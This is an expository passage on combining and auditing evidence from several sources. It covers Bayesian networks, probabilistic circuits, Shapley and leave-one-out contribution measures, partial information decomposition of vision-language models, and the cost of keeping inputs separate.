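At the $20 per micromort that Nathwani said he would pay, the improvement was worth about $6,000 per case, so the extra work would pay for itself after three cases. This estimate is fragile because the loss is zero whenever the best diagnoses agree, so the whole difference comes from six cases for one version and three for the other. The difference has a p-value of 0.08, compared with 0.007 for the ratings.

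Modelling dependence between observed features explained only part of the improvement. The network's rating was more than 1.5 points higher in 12 cases, but the pathologist entered features that depended on each other in only three of them. In five others, the gain came from asking the expert easier questions. For example, he could judge the colour of a cell more accurately when told its type than when he had to average over all types in his head. In two cases, it helped that Nathwani had learned more about one feature since supplying the first set of probabilities.

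In one case, the improvement came from splitting a disease into two subtypes. One subtype always shows dead tissue and sometimes many plasma cells, while the other may lack dead tissue but never has many plasma cells. A sample with many plasma cells and no dead tissue therefore rules out both. Suppose the subtypes are equally common, 40% of the first show many plasma cells, and half of the second lack dead tissue. In the merged disease, 20% of cases then show many plasma cells and 25% lack dead tissue, so a model that assumes independence gives the combination a probability of 0.2 × 0.25 = 5%, when it should be zero. Splitting a hypothesis can remove a dependence like this without adding an arrow between the reports. The bank might get the same benefit from treating stolen cards and account takeovers as separate kinds of fraud.

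The network did worse by the same margin in three cases. In one of them, the developers had raised a probability from zero and forgotten to fill in the tables that depended on it. Such errors are a practical disadvantage of losing modularity.

The evaluation shows that the network reproduced the judgment of Nathwani, who supplied both its probabilities and the standard of comparison. Heckerman and Nathwani chose this standard because an earlier study had compared the two versions with the true diagnoses, and the non-specialist's mistakes in recognising features had completely obscured the difference between them. Recognising features more accurately might therefore have helped patients in an ordinary hospital more than improving the rule for combining them.

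### Reporting a network's reasoning

Every probability in a network can be inspected, but when there are thousands, nobody can check a decision by reading them all. Kyrimi and colleagues generate a three-level summary, which they illustrate with a network that predicts coagulopathy, a failure of the blood to clot, in injured patients.

The first level lists the evidence for and against the result. The program removes each item in turn and measures how much the probability changes. It then checks whether the item moved the probability in the same direction as all the evidence together. In the example, the patient has an 11% probability of coagulopathy, which is 14% higher in relative terms than for an average trauma patient. The supporting evidence includes fluids given before arrival, a low consciousness score and blood in the chest. Normal lactate, a blood pressure of 168 and no long bone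 fracture are evidence against coagulopathy.

The second level names the unobserved variables through which this evidence affects the result, here the severity of tissue injury and the supply of oxygen to the tissues. The patient has a 49% probability of severe injury, more than three times the average, but a 95% probability of a normal oxygen supply. The third level shows how each item of evidence affects these two variables. Blood in the chest, for example, counts against a normal oxygen supply. A doctor who disagrees with the result can use these levels to find the step they dispute.

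Removing one item at a time can miss important evidence. If either of two documents would settle a question alone, removing one changes nothing, so the summary presents both as unimportant. Removing them together would reveal their importance, but the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of items. In the leak example, once the technician has reported the fault, removing the alarm leaves the probability of a leak at 1%. The alarm would therefore not appear in the summary, although it is the reason the fault report matters. Removing both the alarm and the fault report would not reveal this either, because the probability would still be 1%. The program would have to enter the alarm on its own, which raises the probability to 9.2%.

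Kyrimi and colleagues tested the summaries with 16 clinicians and 10 cases. In 71% of responses, the summary contained at least half of the factors the clinician had named as important. Adding the summary to the prediction did not significantly change clinicians' trust in the model and had no effect on what they said they would do next. Clinicians who saw the summary gave higher risk estimates for patients who did have coagulopathy. Many clinicians found the third level too wordy. The researchers chose only cases that the model had predicted correctly, so the study could not test whether the summaries help people notice errors, which is what an auditor would most want to know.

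### Panels that own separate components

Pathfinder relied on one expert, but some decisions draw on many fields. After a nuclear accident, for instance, the authorities need models of the reactor, the weather, the food chain and human health. In *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems*, Smith, Barons and Leonelli (2015) argue that building a single model is usually the wrong way to combine them. It could contain hundreds of thousands of variables, and no single body could take responsibility for every probability in it. It would also soon be out of date, because each group of specialists keeps revising its own part.

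They propose an integrating decision support system instead, in which each panel of experts owns one component and passes on only the outputs that the decision requires. For example, a panel on food production may be able to forecast the yield of every farm, but the system might need only the total that will reach the market. Each panel must also be able to justify its figures if an auditor or regulator asks.

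The components of RODOS, a European system for nuclear emergencies developed after the Chernobyl accident, passed on only their average predictions and dropped the uncertainty. Smith and colleagues, one of whom worked on RODOS, consider this very misleading. Averages are not enough if, for example, two quantities vary together and the decision depends on their product.

Before the panels start work, everyone must agree on three things: which policies are under consideration, what kinds of outcome matter, and which variables depend on which. Smith and colleagues then prove that a central decision-maker can coherently adopt every panel's beliefs if four conditions hold, provided that the outputs are sufficient to score each policy:

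1. The evidence admitted to the system consists of what all the panels share and what each panel has about its own field.
2. The evidence that a panel collects for its own field provides no further information about the other panels' fields.
3. No panel has used evidence that another panel would also need in order to revise its own estimates.
4. Given the shared evidence, what is uncertain in one panel's field is independent of what is uncertain in another's.

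If these conditions hold at the start, they continue to hold as long as the likelihood of new data separates into a product of one factor per panel. If it doesn't, the panels can no longer update on their own without making the whole system incoherent.

For example, one panel might estimate how often food is contaminated, and another how often quality control would fail to stop contaminated food. The public is exposed only if both happen. In a sample of 100 items, each problem occurs 50 times, so each panel reports 0.5 and the system multiplies these to get 0.25. But the two problems occur together in only 5 items, so an analyst with both panels' data would put the probability of exposure at about 0.05. Both panels read their own data correctly, and neither could have found the error without seeing the other's data.

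The conditions therefore require rules about which data the system will accept. Smith and colleagues would also exclude evidence, such as an unpublished study, that the centre could not defend in public, even if a panel finds it convincing. The result is a cautious baseline for discussion, which may differ from what the experts believe.

This design still needs agreement on how the variables are connected. The two sides in a criminal trial may not agree on this, so Neil and colleagues keep a separate network for each side and take a weighted average of the results. Each network's weight depends on how probable it made the facts that emerged at the trial. Suppose the two networks start with equal weights. The prosecution's network gives those facts a probability of 6% and guilt a probability of 95%, while the defence's gives them 2% and 40%. The weights become 75% and 25%, and the average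 probability of guilt is 81%. A reviewer can see both accounts and how much each counted, which a single compromise network would hide.

### Probabilistic circuits

Experts drew the arrows in these networks. When the sources are neural networks that output probabilities, it may be easier to learn from data how their outputs depend on each other. But exact inference in a learned Bayesian network can be very slow. *Credibility-Aware Multi-Modal Fusion Using Probabilistic Circuits* (Sidheekh, Tenali and colleagues, 2024) uses probabilistic circuits, which keep inference fast.

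A probabilistic circuit calculates a joint probability from simple parts. Its leaves are distributions over single variables. Product nodes multiply distributions over different variables, which treats those variables as independent, and sum nodes take weighted averages of distributions over the same variables. The averaging allows the circuit to represent dependence.

The bank's travelling customers can serve as an example. Suppose that 20% of genuine payments come from travellers, who have high scores 9% of the time and send messages 30% of the time. For other genuine payments, the figures are 1.5% and 5%. The two reports are independent within each group, so the probability that a genuine payment has both is

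0.2 × 0.09 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.015 × 0.05 = 0.006

This is 0.6%, twice what independence across all genuine payments would imply. To remove the message, the bank replaces its two leaves by 1, because the probabilities of "message" and "no message" sum to 1:

0.2 × 0.09 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.015 × 1 = 0.03

This is exactly the probability of a high score alone. The bank need not retrain the circuit or invent a substitute for the missing message. The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the circuit if every product node multiplies distributions over separate variables and every sum node averages distributions over the same variables.

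Sidheekh and colleagues use this kind of removal to define a source's credibility, as the divergence between the final probabilities with and without the source. One measure of divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for a yes-or-no question is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

where p is the probability with the source and q is the probability without it. Suppose that 1% of payments are fraudulent and that the reports are independent among those, with the frequencies used before. Leaving the device record aside, the score and the message together give a 23.3% probability of fraud. Removing the message lowers this to 16.8%, a divergence of 0.014. Removing the score lowers it to 2.9%, a divergence of 0.301. Dividing each by their total gives the score 96% of the credibility and the message 4%.

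"Credibility" is a misleading name for this quantity, because it measures influence. A faulty source that pushes the result far in the wrong direction also causes a large divergence. Sidheekh and colleagues prove a lower bound on a source's average credibility that rises as its output becomes more predictable from the others. The bound does not support their conclusion that a less noisy source will always score higher, because a noisy source may score far above its own bound.

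To reach a decision, the circuit can calculate the probability of each answer directly, or the system can average the readers' probabilities using the credibility scores as weights. In both cases, the circuit's parameters are fixed after training. The sum nodes usually come from a randomly generated structure, so they don't have labels such as "travelling" that an auditor could read.

### Trust that depends on the context

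A camera may be reliable in daylight and nearly useless in a dark tunnel. In *Context-specific Credibility-aware Multimodal Fusion with Conditional Probabilistic Circuits*, Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues (2026) present C2MF, a system that adjusts its trust in each source from case to case. It has four steps:

1. A separate neural network reads each source and outputs a probability for each possible answer.
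2. Another network combines the internal representations of all the sources into a list of numbers that describes the context, including signs that a source is corrupted.
3. A further network uses the context to set the weights of the circuit's sum nodes.
4. The circuit combines the readers' probabilities into a final answer.

The system still measures a source's credibility by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the results with and without that source, but it now uses the weights for that particular case.

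To test C2MF, Tenali and colleagues created a benchmark in which sources contradict each other. One part pairs images of handwritten digits with recordings of spoken digits. The researchers replaced images of 1, 5 and 8, and recordings of 0, 6 and 7, with examples of other digits. The other part pairs colour and depth images of indoor scenes and corrupts them in a similar way. In training, they corrupted 70% of the examples in the affected classes, and in testing they varied the share. When they trained the whole system together, the circuits that calculate the answer directly had these accuracies:

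| Share corrupted in the affected classes | 0% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fixed weights | 99.0% | 84.6% | 77.4% | 70.1% |
| Digits, context-dependent weights | 99.2% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Indoor scenes, fixed weights | 50.2% | 52.5% | 52.7% | 53.7% |
| Indoor scenes, context-dependent weights | 59.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% | 61.0% |

The largest gain is just over 29 percentage points, on fully corrupted digits. The fixed circuit's 70% is about what a system would score if it always trusted the same source and misclassified the three digits corrupted in that source. Training the readers first and leaving them unchanged while training the rest gave almost the same gain on digits, 28.9 points, and raised the gain on indoor scenes to 15.1 points, so context-dependent trust can work with separately trained readers.

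The benchmark probably makes the method look better than it is. Only images of 1, 5 and 8 are corrupted, so recognising a corrupted image narrows the answer to three digits. This may be why accuracy on digits rises slightly as the corruption increases. Tenali and colleagues acknowledge that their corruptions are artificial and tied to the answer, and that real sensor failures may be more random. On indoor scenes, the method has much of its advantage even when the test data are not corrupted.

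The extra networks also weaken two of the circuit's advantages. C2MF can no longer handle a missing source, because it needs all of them to work out the context. For the same reason, removing a source is exact only inside the circuit. If the system removes a corrupted image to measure its credibility, it still weights the recording using a context that includes the image. The measure therefore leaves out any effect the image had by changing how much the system trusted the recording.

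Tenali and colleagues describe their credibility measure as an audit trail. If the bank stored the readers' outputs and the circuit's weights for each payment, an auditor could recompute the final probability and see how other weights would change it. But the weights come from a neural network, and the auditor couldn't tell from the circuit why that network gave the device record a large weight for one payment and almost none for the next.

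## Measuring what each source contributed

An auditor who asks how much the customer's message contributed to the bank's decision may get several correct answers. In the bank's original table, the only answer on the log-odds scale was +1.10, because the sources were conditionally independent. But for the travelling customers, where high scores and messages tend to occur together, the message's contribution is +1.10, +0.75 or +0.41, depending on how contribution is defined.

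### Four definitions of contribution

Write L(S) for the log-odds of fraud given a set S of reports. Four common definitions compare L with and without the report from source i:

| Definition | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weight alone | L(i) − L(no reports) | How far would this report move the prior if the bank had nothing else? |
| Conditional weight | L(C and i) − L(C) | How much does it add to the reports C that the bank has already entered? |
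| Leave-one-out | L(all) − L(all except i) | How much would the result change if the bank removed it? |
| Shapley value | Average conditional weight over all orders | What share of the total should it get if no order is special? |

The weight alone is the ordinary weight of evidence. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues write the conditional weight of a report e as

ln [P(e | H, C) / P(e | not-H, C)]

which is the same logarithm, calculated only among cases that also have the reports C. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the players. With n sources, it is the sum, over every set S that leaves out source i, of

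[|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [L(S and i) − L(S)]

where |S| is the number of reports in S. The first factor is the proportion of orders in which exactly the reports in S come before i.

For the travelling customers, 18% of fraudulent payments and 0.6% of genuine ones have both a high score and a message, so the joint likelihood ratio is 30 and the two reports together add 3.40 to the log-odds. If the bank enters the score first, it has a ratio of 20 and the message then has one of 1.5. If the bank enters the message first, it has a ratio of 3. Among genuine payments with a message, 6% have a high score instead of the usual 3%, so the score's ratio falls to 10. Leaving the device record aside, the definitions give these contributions (rounding affects some sums):

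| Definition | Score | Message | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight alone | 3.00 | 1.10 | 4.09 |
| Conditional weight, score first | 3.00 | 0.41 | 3.40 |
| Conditional weight, message first | 2.30 | 1.10 | 3.40 |
| Leave-one-out | 2.30 | 0.41 | 2.71 |
| Shapley value | 2.65 | 0.75 | 3.40 |

The two reports overlap by 0.69. Using the weights alone counts this overlap twice, and leave-one-out leaves it out. Adding the reports one at a time credits the overlap to whichever comes first, while the Shapley value splits it equally between them.

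The choice of scale can also change which source appears more influential, even when the sources are independent. In the bank's original table, removing the message lowers the probability of fraud by 14.1 percentage points, and removing the device record raises it by 14.5. By this measure the device record had slightly more influence, but in log-odds the message had clearly more, at 1.10 against 0.69. Percentage points show how close a report came to changing the decision, while log-odds measure the strength of the evidence.

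### Copies and combinations

In the earlier example, the supplier's score is an exact copy of the bank's own score, which has a likelihood ratio of 20. Together the two scores add 3.00 to the log-odds. Leave-one-out gives each score a contribution of zero, because removing either one changes nothing, while the Shapley value gives each 1.50.

In the opposite case, neither source can answer the question alone. For example, the exclusive-or of two bits is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. If both bits are fair coin tosses, learning one of them leaves the answer at 50:50, so each bit alone carries no information about it. Together they determine the answer, which takes one bit of information, and removing either source loses all of that information.

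Certainty is infinite on the log-odds scale, so a comparison with the two copies needs a slightly noisy version. If the answer follows the exclusive-or rule 20 times out of 21, the two bits together have a likelihood ratio of 20:

| Definition | Each of two copies | Each of two exclusive-or bits |
|---|---|---|
| Weight alone | 3.00 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 3.00 |
| Shapley value | 1.50 | 1.50 |

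The Shapley values are identical, although the bank could safely drop one of the copies but neither of the bits. An auditor therefore needs more than a source's Shapley value to tell whether the bank could manage without it. Because a Shapley value is an average, it can also hide that a report matters only alongside another. In the leak example, where a sensor fault explains away an alarm, the Shapley values are +1.15 for the alarm and −1.15 for the fault report, although the fault report alone is not evidence about leaks.

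### Order and the audit report

The total does not depend on the order because it is the logarithm of a single ratio, P(e₁, e₂ | H) / P(e₁, e₂ | not-H). The rules of probability allow two ways of splitting each of these joint probabilities:

P(e₁, e₂ | H) = P(e₁ | H) × P(e₂ | e₁, H) = P(e₂ | H) × P(e₁ | e₂, H)

Both products are equal, but their factors differ whenever the reports depend on each other. The order is a bookkeeping choice, so someone could make a source look unimportant by entering it after the sources it overlaps with.

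The bank should therefore fix the order before it sees any cases and state it in the audit report. A sensible rule is to enter original sources before anything derived from them. The bank's own model would then get 3.00 and the supplier's copy 0, which matches what the bank learned from each. The Shapley value treats the two scores alike, and a third copy would reduce each share to 1.00.

The report should also show each source's weight alone and its leave-one-out figure beside its conditional weight. If the weight alone differs from the leave-one-out figure, the source overlaps or interacts with others. For exact copies, the weight alone would be 3.00 and the leave-one-out figure 0. For the exclusive-or bits, these values would be reversed. For sources with a shared origin, the bank should also report the effect of removing the whole group. It is unclear whether reviewers can make good use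 of so many figures.

The same report can include Shapley values if the number of sources is small. Ten sources can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, but the calculation needs only the log-odds for each of the 1,024 possible sets of reports. An explicit probability model can compute these quickly. If each set requires another run of a large neural network, the bank would have to sample some of the orders and accept approximate values.

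When there are more than two hypotheses, the report also has to state which alternative each hypothesis is compared with. If an unfamiliar phone is equally common in stolen-card and account-takeover cases, it has zero weight between those two, but a positive weight for either against a genuine payment. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues make these comparisons in stages. In their medical example, an explanation might first show why the evidence favours viral diseases over bacterial ones, then why it favours a particular virus.

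### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, separates the information that sources share from the information they provide only in combination. It starts from mutual information, I(X; Y), which is the average amount, in bits, by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. The decomposition usually describes an average over many cases instead of a single decision.

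For two sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, the method divides the information into four parts, none of them negative. R is redundant information, which either source could supply. U₁ and U₂ are unique to one source. S is synergistic and available only from both together. As *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) sets out, the parts must satisfy three equations:

I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

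I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, give an example with a target of three fair bits. One source contains the first bit, the second bit, and the third bit scrambled with a random key. The other contains the second bit and the key. The first bit is unique to one source, the second is redundant, and the third is synergistic because recovering it requires both the scrambled bit and the key.

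The earlier definitions mix these parts. When they are applied to information instead of log-odds, the contribution of source 1 alone is R + U₁, its leave-one-out contribution is U₁ + S, and its Shapley value is U₁ + (R + S)/2. The Shapley value therefore weights redundancy and synergy equally, which is why it was the same for the copies and the exclusive-or.

Three equations cannot determine four unknowns. Suppose the bank has two documents about a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally common. Each document states the correct answer in 60% of cases and is silent in the rest, but they are never both silent. Each alone carries 0.6 bits and together they carry 1 bit. These totals fit both of the following splits, and any split in between:

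| | Redundant | Unique to each | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Split B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

Fixing any one part determines the others, so one extra definition is enough. The studies below mostly use one that Nils Bertschinger and colleagues published in 2014. It keeps the relationship between each source and the target as it is, but allows any relationship between the two sources. Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions*, state the resulting definition of synergy as

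S = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − min I_Q(X₁, X₂; Y)

where Q ranges over all distributions that leave the pairs (X₁, Y) and (X₂, Y) unchanged. The minimum is the least that the two sources could jointly reveal, given what each reveals alone.

For the two documents, the minimum is 0.6 bits, because both could have lacked the answer in the same cases. The synergy is therefore 0.4 bits, as in split B. But in every actual case at least one document gives the answer. Counting case by case would lead to split A, since both documents give the answer in 20% of cases and only one does in the other 80%. Under the 2014 definition, sources can have synergy because each gives answers the other lacks, even when no one has to combine them to reach an answer.

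The choice of definition makes no difference in the two extreme cases. Exact copies have only redundancy, and the exclusive-or has only synergy.

### Contribution to the output and value as evidence

All of these measures need a target, either the true answer or the system's own output. For example, if the bank double-counts the supplier's copy, the copy adds 3.00 to the log-odds, a large contribution to the output, but it has no value as evidence about the true answer.

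A model that ignores an image gets nothing from it, however much the image reveals about the answer. Rerunning a system without a source measures the source's contribution to the output and needs no labelled data, but measuring its value as evidence requires cases with known outcomes. An audit report should state which of these measurements it contains, since heavy reliance on a source with little evidential value is a fault that the auditor would want to find.

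### Studies of vision-language models

The largest recent applications of partial information decomposition concern vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) analysed 26 open models with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters on four multiple-choice benchmarks: MMBench for general reasoning, POPE for whether an object is present, Reefknot for relations between objects, and PMC-VQA for medical images. For each question, they ran the model with both inputs, then with random noise replacing the image, then with noise replacing the question. They used the results in an estimator called BATCH to divide the information about the model's own answer.

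Synergy had a larger share on MMBench and POPE, and information unique to the text had a larger share on Reefknot and PMC-VQA. The Qwen and InternVL families relied more on synergy, while Gemma 3 and Cambrian relied more on the text. On MMBench and POPE, models with more synergy tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.75. On the other two benchmarks, the correlations were only 0.36 and 0.43.

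Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, found broadly the same pattern in 20 models on six benchmarks. One of the two additions was MMStar, whose designers tried to exclude questions that a model could answer without the image. Two models show the contrast:

| Model and benchmark | Synergy (bits) | Unique to text (bits) | Accuracy | Accuracy without the image |
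|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMStar | 1.12 | 0.58 | 60.7% | 46.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMStar | 0.14 | 1.72 | 56.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, PMC-VQA | 0.32 | 0.65 | 53.1% | 50.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B, PMC-VQA | 0.02 | 2.00 | 53.4% | 53.2% |

On the medical questions, the two models are about equally accurate and neither gains much from the image. On MMStar, Gemma hardly uses the image either. It answers 55.8% of the questions correctly without the image, which is surprisingly high for questions meant to require one. The wording may reveal some answers, or the questions may have been in its training data.

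Both studies also found almost no information unique to the image, which seems odd for questions about images. The likely reason is that they isolated the image by replacing the question with noise, which left the model without the question or the meanings of options A to D. The image alone then appears to carry no information about the answer, so R and the image's unique part must both be close to zero. The synergy term is then just the information the image adds once the model has the question.

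Another analysis by Fang and colleagues supports this explanation. They gave three models questions about music videos and decomposed the contributions of picture and sound, keeping the question in every run. Information unique to the picture was now the largest part in most comparisons. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, on questions meant to require both picture and sound, it was 1.42, compared with 0.65 for information unique to the sound and 0.32 for synergy.

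The choice of sources matters as much. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, studied two LLaVA models on six question types and attributed about 82% of the information at the final layer to language alone. They put synergy below 2%, but their figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B imply 2.5% to 11%, depending on the question type. In the same model, Xiu and colleagues found that synergy jumps at the final layer while information unique to text drops.

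These results conflict less than they seem to. Wu and colleagues defined the language source as the model's internal state at the positions of the question's words. By the final layer, that state includes whatever the model has copied from the image, so their 82% does not mean that the model answered mainly from the question. They also used task labels as the target and a different definition of redundancy.

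Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a geometric definition instead in *GeoPID*, a study of 22 models on 14 benchmarks. They compared the directions that image and text occupy in a model's internal representations, and measured how much information about the answer lies along shared directions and along those specific to one input. For synergy, they compared matched and mismatched image-text pairs on the information that lies outside the main directions for both inputs. The four measures need not add up to the total information, and synergy can be negative. With this definition, information unique to the image was no longer negligible. It was highest for questions that depend on visual detail, and among questions that required the image, it was higher when the model answered correctly.

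### How researchers checked the estimates

Xiu and colleagues checked their synergy estimates by removing the image and measuring the fall in accuracy. Models with higher estimates lost more accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.81 on MMBench and 0.74 on POPE, but only 0.46 and 0.40 on the other two benchmarks. These correlations support the estimates less than they appear to, because synergy as they define it is already close to a measure of what the image adds. The results hardly changed when they varied two technical settings, which shows that the estimates are stable but doesn't show that they are accurate.

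Artificial data with a known answer provide a harder test. Zhao and colleagues generated data in which the true synergy was 0.56 and the other parts were zero. BATCH, the estimator used in both of the large studies above, estimated synergy at 0.15 and redundancy at 0.11. Their own method came closer but still estimated synergy at only 0.30. The true split is unknown for MOSI, a set of real video clips labelled for sentiment. On those clips, BATCH attributed most of the information from picture and sound to synergy, while the new method attributed more to redundancy and to sound alone.

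Some of the reported totals are also too large to be correct. A yes-or-no answer can carry at most 1 bit. POPE has only yes-or-no answers, but the four parts that Fang and colleagues report for it add up to more than 1 bit for most of the 20 models, and to 1.38 bits for one. The totals of Wu and colleagues average about 22 bits, which would require some five million equally likely answers. Differences between models may still be informative, but the values themselves are not reliable enough to report as measurements in an audit.

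Interventions test whether the parts correspond to anything in the model's behaviour. Wu and colleagues blocked the route that carries information from the image to the question's positions. They predicted that vision-unique information, synergy and the total would all rise, and all three did for two of the six question types. Kim and colleagues amplified the image's representation along the directions specific to it, without retraining, and achieved an average relative gain in accuracy of 7.63%. This suggests that those directions affect the answers, but it does not confirm the size of any part.

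Fang and colleagues tested whether the decomposition is more useful than removing the image. They calculated scores for 3,000 training questions, then gave more weight to those where the model seemed able to combine image and text more than it did, and less to those it seemed to answer from the text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then scored 64.3% on MMStar, compared with 62.0% after training with equal weights. Choosing questions by how much the image reduced the model's uncertainty gave 63.0%, 1.3 points below the full decomposition (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 2.4). For Gemma 3 12B, which relies heavily on text, the same method lowered the score from 56.2% to 54.3%.

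## What accuracy is lost when sources are kept separate

A system that keeps sources separate can miss evidence that appears only when the sources are combined, but in several experiments such systems were more accurate.

### When separation costs nothing

Separation costs nothing if the log-odds of the hypothesis are a sum of one term per source:

log-odds = c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + …

Here c is a constant, x₁ is the content of source 1, and g₁ depends only on that source. If every reader reports its term in full, adding the terms gives the same probability as the best possible joint model. A reader that rounds its term to "suspicious" or "not suspicious" may still lose accuracy, but that loss comes from the rounding, not from keeping the sources separate.

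If the sources are conditionally independent, the log-odds are always a sum of this form, with the weights of evidence as its terms. The log-odds for some dependent sources also take this form. Under the normal-distribution assumptions used earlier, the log-odds for two overlapping risk scores are still a sum, so the bank can keep separate readers for them if it fits the terms jointly.

The sum fails when sources interact. Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, give the example of sarcasm, which people recognise from a conflict between the literal words and what they see or hear. Suppose that a post has a caption and a photograph, and that the log-odds of sarcasm are:

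| Caption | Sunny meadow | Flooded meadow |
|---|---|---|
| "Perfect picnic weather" | −2 | +2 |
| "Dreadful picnic weather" | +2 | −2 |

Changing the caption reverses what the picture implies. This is the exclusive-or pattern from the previous section, so no sum of a caption term and a picture term has the right sign for all four combinations of caption and picture.

Milder interactions change the probabilities but not always the decision. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, note that additive models can fit 14 of the 16 possible rules for turning two yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer. The exceptions are "the inputs differ" and "the inputs match". But when they sampled over 5 million random logical rules with three yes-or-no features in each input, additive models could not fit any of them perfectly.

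### Additive projection

A joint model may beat an additive one only because it is larger or better tuned, so comparing the two is a poor test of whether interactions matter. Hessel and Lee instead remove the interactions from a trained model and measure how far its accuracy falls. Their method, empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP), works as follows:

1. Take N test cases, each with a text and an image.
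2. Run the model on every text with every image, including the mismatched pairs, and record the N² scores before the model converts them to probabilities.
3. Average each text's scores over all the images, and each image's scores over all the texts.
4. Give each real pair a new score: its text average plus its image average, minus the overall average.
5. Measure the accuracy of the new scores.

Their worked example has three pairs, whose original scores lie on the diagonal:

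| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Text average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | −1.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.40 |
| Text 2 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.63 |
| Text 3 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.57 |
| Image average | 0.20 | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The first pair's new score is −0.40 + 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.8, instead of −1.3. The other two pairs' scores become 2.1 and 0.5. No score changes sign, so the three decisions stay the same. But in the sarcasm table every average is zero, so the projection returns 50% for every post.

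Hessel and Lee prove that the new scores are the closest additive approximation to the model, measured by squared distance over all N² combinations. The method needs no retraining, but 500 cases require 250,000 runs of the model. For large test sets, they suggest repeating it on random samples of about 500.

The first tests used tasks designed to require interaction. In the synthetic task, a neural network had to decide whether two hidden vectors pointed in broadly the same direction, with one encoded as the text input and the other as the image input. LXMERT, a leading model at the time, answered questions about pictures from the VQA2 and GQA datasets.

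| Task | Full model | After projection | Guessing or most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 99.0% | 53.8% | 50% |
| VQA2 | 70.3% | 40.5% | 23.4% |
| GQA | 60.3% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The next tests covered seven ordinary tasks, such as classifying the intent of Instagram posts and predicting which Reddit post would be more popular. On six of them, the projection changed the score by less than half a point. On the seventh, a task about how a tweet's text relates to its picture, the score fell from 53.4 to 51.0.

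On one of the Twitter sentiment tasks, a model that could use interactions scored 80.9% and a linear additive model scored 76.1%. The first model still scored 80.7% after projection, so almost all of its advantage came from modeling each input better, not from interactions. Comparing the two models' original scores would not have shown this.

Hessel and Lee tested models available in 2020 and did not establish why the projection reduced accuracy so little. The tasks may not need interactions, or the models may have had too little data to learn them.

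### Later models and benchmarks

Studies of more recent models have used simpler tests that remove or replace one input. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gave five models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the questions from 18 vision-language benchmarks without the images. The models still answered 51.2% of the questions correctly on MMMU, which tests college-level knowledge, and 66.7% on AI2D, which is about diagrams. The study discarded 40.7% of the 23,250 questions as answerable from the text. A question counted as answerable if the models' average accuracy on it was above 50%, or above 80% for yes-or-no questions.

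Madaan and colleagues swapped images and questions between benchmark items instead of removing them, so the models still received normal inputs. They measured accuracy with the correct pair, with only the image swapped, with only the question swapped, and with both swapped. Only four of 23 benchmarks (MME, POPE, COCO and V*) depended almost entirely on having the right image and question together. On MMBench, models given the right image and the wrong question scored 41 points above chance, probably because they could pick the answer option that best matched the image. The main results come from three models released in 2024, but Qwen3-VL, from late 2025, showed similar biases.

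An additive design would probably lose most on those four benchmarks. For the others, the results do not show how large the loss would be, because a model may answer half the questions from the text and need both inputs for the rest. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* therefore classifies individual questions. To check its classifications, people labelled 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks by whether they could be answered from the image alone, the text alone, either one, or only the two together. The study warns against relying on models' answers alone, because a model that reads charts badly may fail a question whatever evidence the question requires.

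### Under-use of inputs in joint training

Joint training can also make a system worse at reading its individual inputs. In *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning*, Du, Teng and colleagues (2023) trained networks on two inputs together, then froze the part that read each input and fitted a simple classifier to its output. On UCF101, a set of human action clips, the classifier for motion between frames was 48.1% accurate when that part had been trained jointly and 75.0% when it had been trained alone.

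They call this "modality laziness" and attribute it to the network learning the easiest features first. Once those features are enough to fit the training examples, further training does little to teach the network the harder ones, even if they would help on new cases. A network trained on one input has fewer easy features available, so it has to learn more of what that input contains.

Their results allow a comparison of three designs:

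| Dataset | Plain joint training | Separate readers, predictions averaged | Separate readers, linear classifier fitted on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Sound (video and audio) | 49.5% | 46.1% | 51.0% |
| Kinetics-400 (video and audio) | 74.3% | 74.8% | 76.4% |
| UCF101 (images and motion) | 82.3% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
| ModelNet40 (two views of an object) | 90.1% | 91.9% | 91.7% |

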